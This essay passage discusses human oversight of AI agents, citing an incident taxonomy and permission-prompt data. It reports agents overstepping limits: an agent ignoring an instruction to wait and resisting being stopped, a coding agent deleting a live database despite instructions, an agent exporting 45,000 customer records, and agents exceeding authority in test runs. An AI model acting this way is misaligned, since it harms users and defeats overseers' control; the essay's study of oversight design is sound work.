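Wang and colleagues sorted 695 publicly documented incidents from 2016 to 2026 into twelve kinds of failure between people and AI agents. They assigned 42 to "intervention or handoff failure", in which someone recognises a problem but can't regain control, and they use the inbox case as an example.

That category describes Yue's failed attempts to stop the agent. Other categories better fit the agent's earlier failure to wait. Wang and colleagues' "insufficient control" category includes a Replit coding agent that deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. Their "no timely intervention" category includes a financial firm's agent that exported 45,000 customer records because no approval step prevented it. Of the 60 incidents in that category, 54 involved agents working largely by themselves.

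Clippy is too old for the collection, and a modern equivalent would have no obvious place in it, because none of the twelve kinds covers needless interruption. This is partly because Wang and colleagues required a public report of an actual failure or harm, and people don't file reports about agents that ask too many pointless questions.

The collection could still include the consequences of those questions, classified as something else. Wang and colleagues warn that an approval step can become a rubber stamp. If a user worn down by needless prompts approves a harmful action, the incident may be recorded as an error that nobody noticed in time, with no mention of the prompts.

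### Asking for control and approving nearly everything

Anthropic's records show that people who say they want to be asked go on to approve almost every prompt. Someone who approves almost everything can still want to be asked about a few actions. Suppose an agent asks before 100 actions, four of which send something to another person. A user who cares only about those four, refuses two of them and approves the rest has an approval rate of 98%. The user had the control they wanted over those four actions but didn't need the other 96 prompts.

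People also answer surveys and permission prompts in different situations. Someone answering a survey imagines an agent about to spend money or write to their boss, and being asked seems to take no effort. At work, the same person may be in the middle of an email when the agent asks to list the files in a folder. The people surveyed and the people answering prompts are often different, too. The Virginia Tech students had hardly used agents, whereas the approval rate comes from Claude Code users who had not switched their prompts off.

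Another possible explanation is that people value having the last word even when they don't use it to check anything. The students' ratings give some support to this, and one person in Google DeepMind's interviews trusted the agent's work despite being unable to evaluate it. An approval prompt can satisfy the wish for control without protecting the user, so designers can't treat demand for these prompts as evidence that people will read them.

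The wish is still useful evidence about where to put the prompts. The students and many people in the UK survey distinguished important steps from routine ones. An agent that asks before every command ignores that distinction.

### Why famous cases mislead about frequency

Yue's post drew nearly 10 million views, according to Ahmed. It was memorable because an expert in keeping AI under control had lost control of one. We can't tell from the post or its popularity how often agents ignore an instruction to wait, because we would also need the number of sessions in which they did wait, and people rarely post about those.

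Fame also distorts the comparison between the two errors. Suppose a million people each spend 100 seconds a day on an agent's needless prompts, and one of them loses an inbox. The lost inbox makes the news, but nobody writes about the prompts, which take up nearly 28,000 hours a day. Clippy did become famous for its interruptions, even though each did little harm, because millions of people had encountered it. A lost inbox may well matter more than many wasted minutes, but designers can't work out how to weigh the two errors from how famous each one is.

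Personal experience can mislead in the other direction. If an agent ignored an instruction in one session out of twenty, about a fifth of users would not see it happen in 30 sessions, and they would reasonably but mistakenly feel reassured.

Researchers who run tests at least count the successes as well as the failures. SmarterArticles reports that researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. The researchers chose the tasks, so the figure isn't the rate in ordinary use. The inbox case's 10 million views don't show how common such failures are, but the test results suggest that it was not a freak event.
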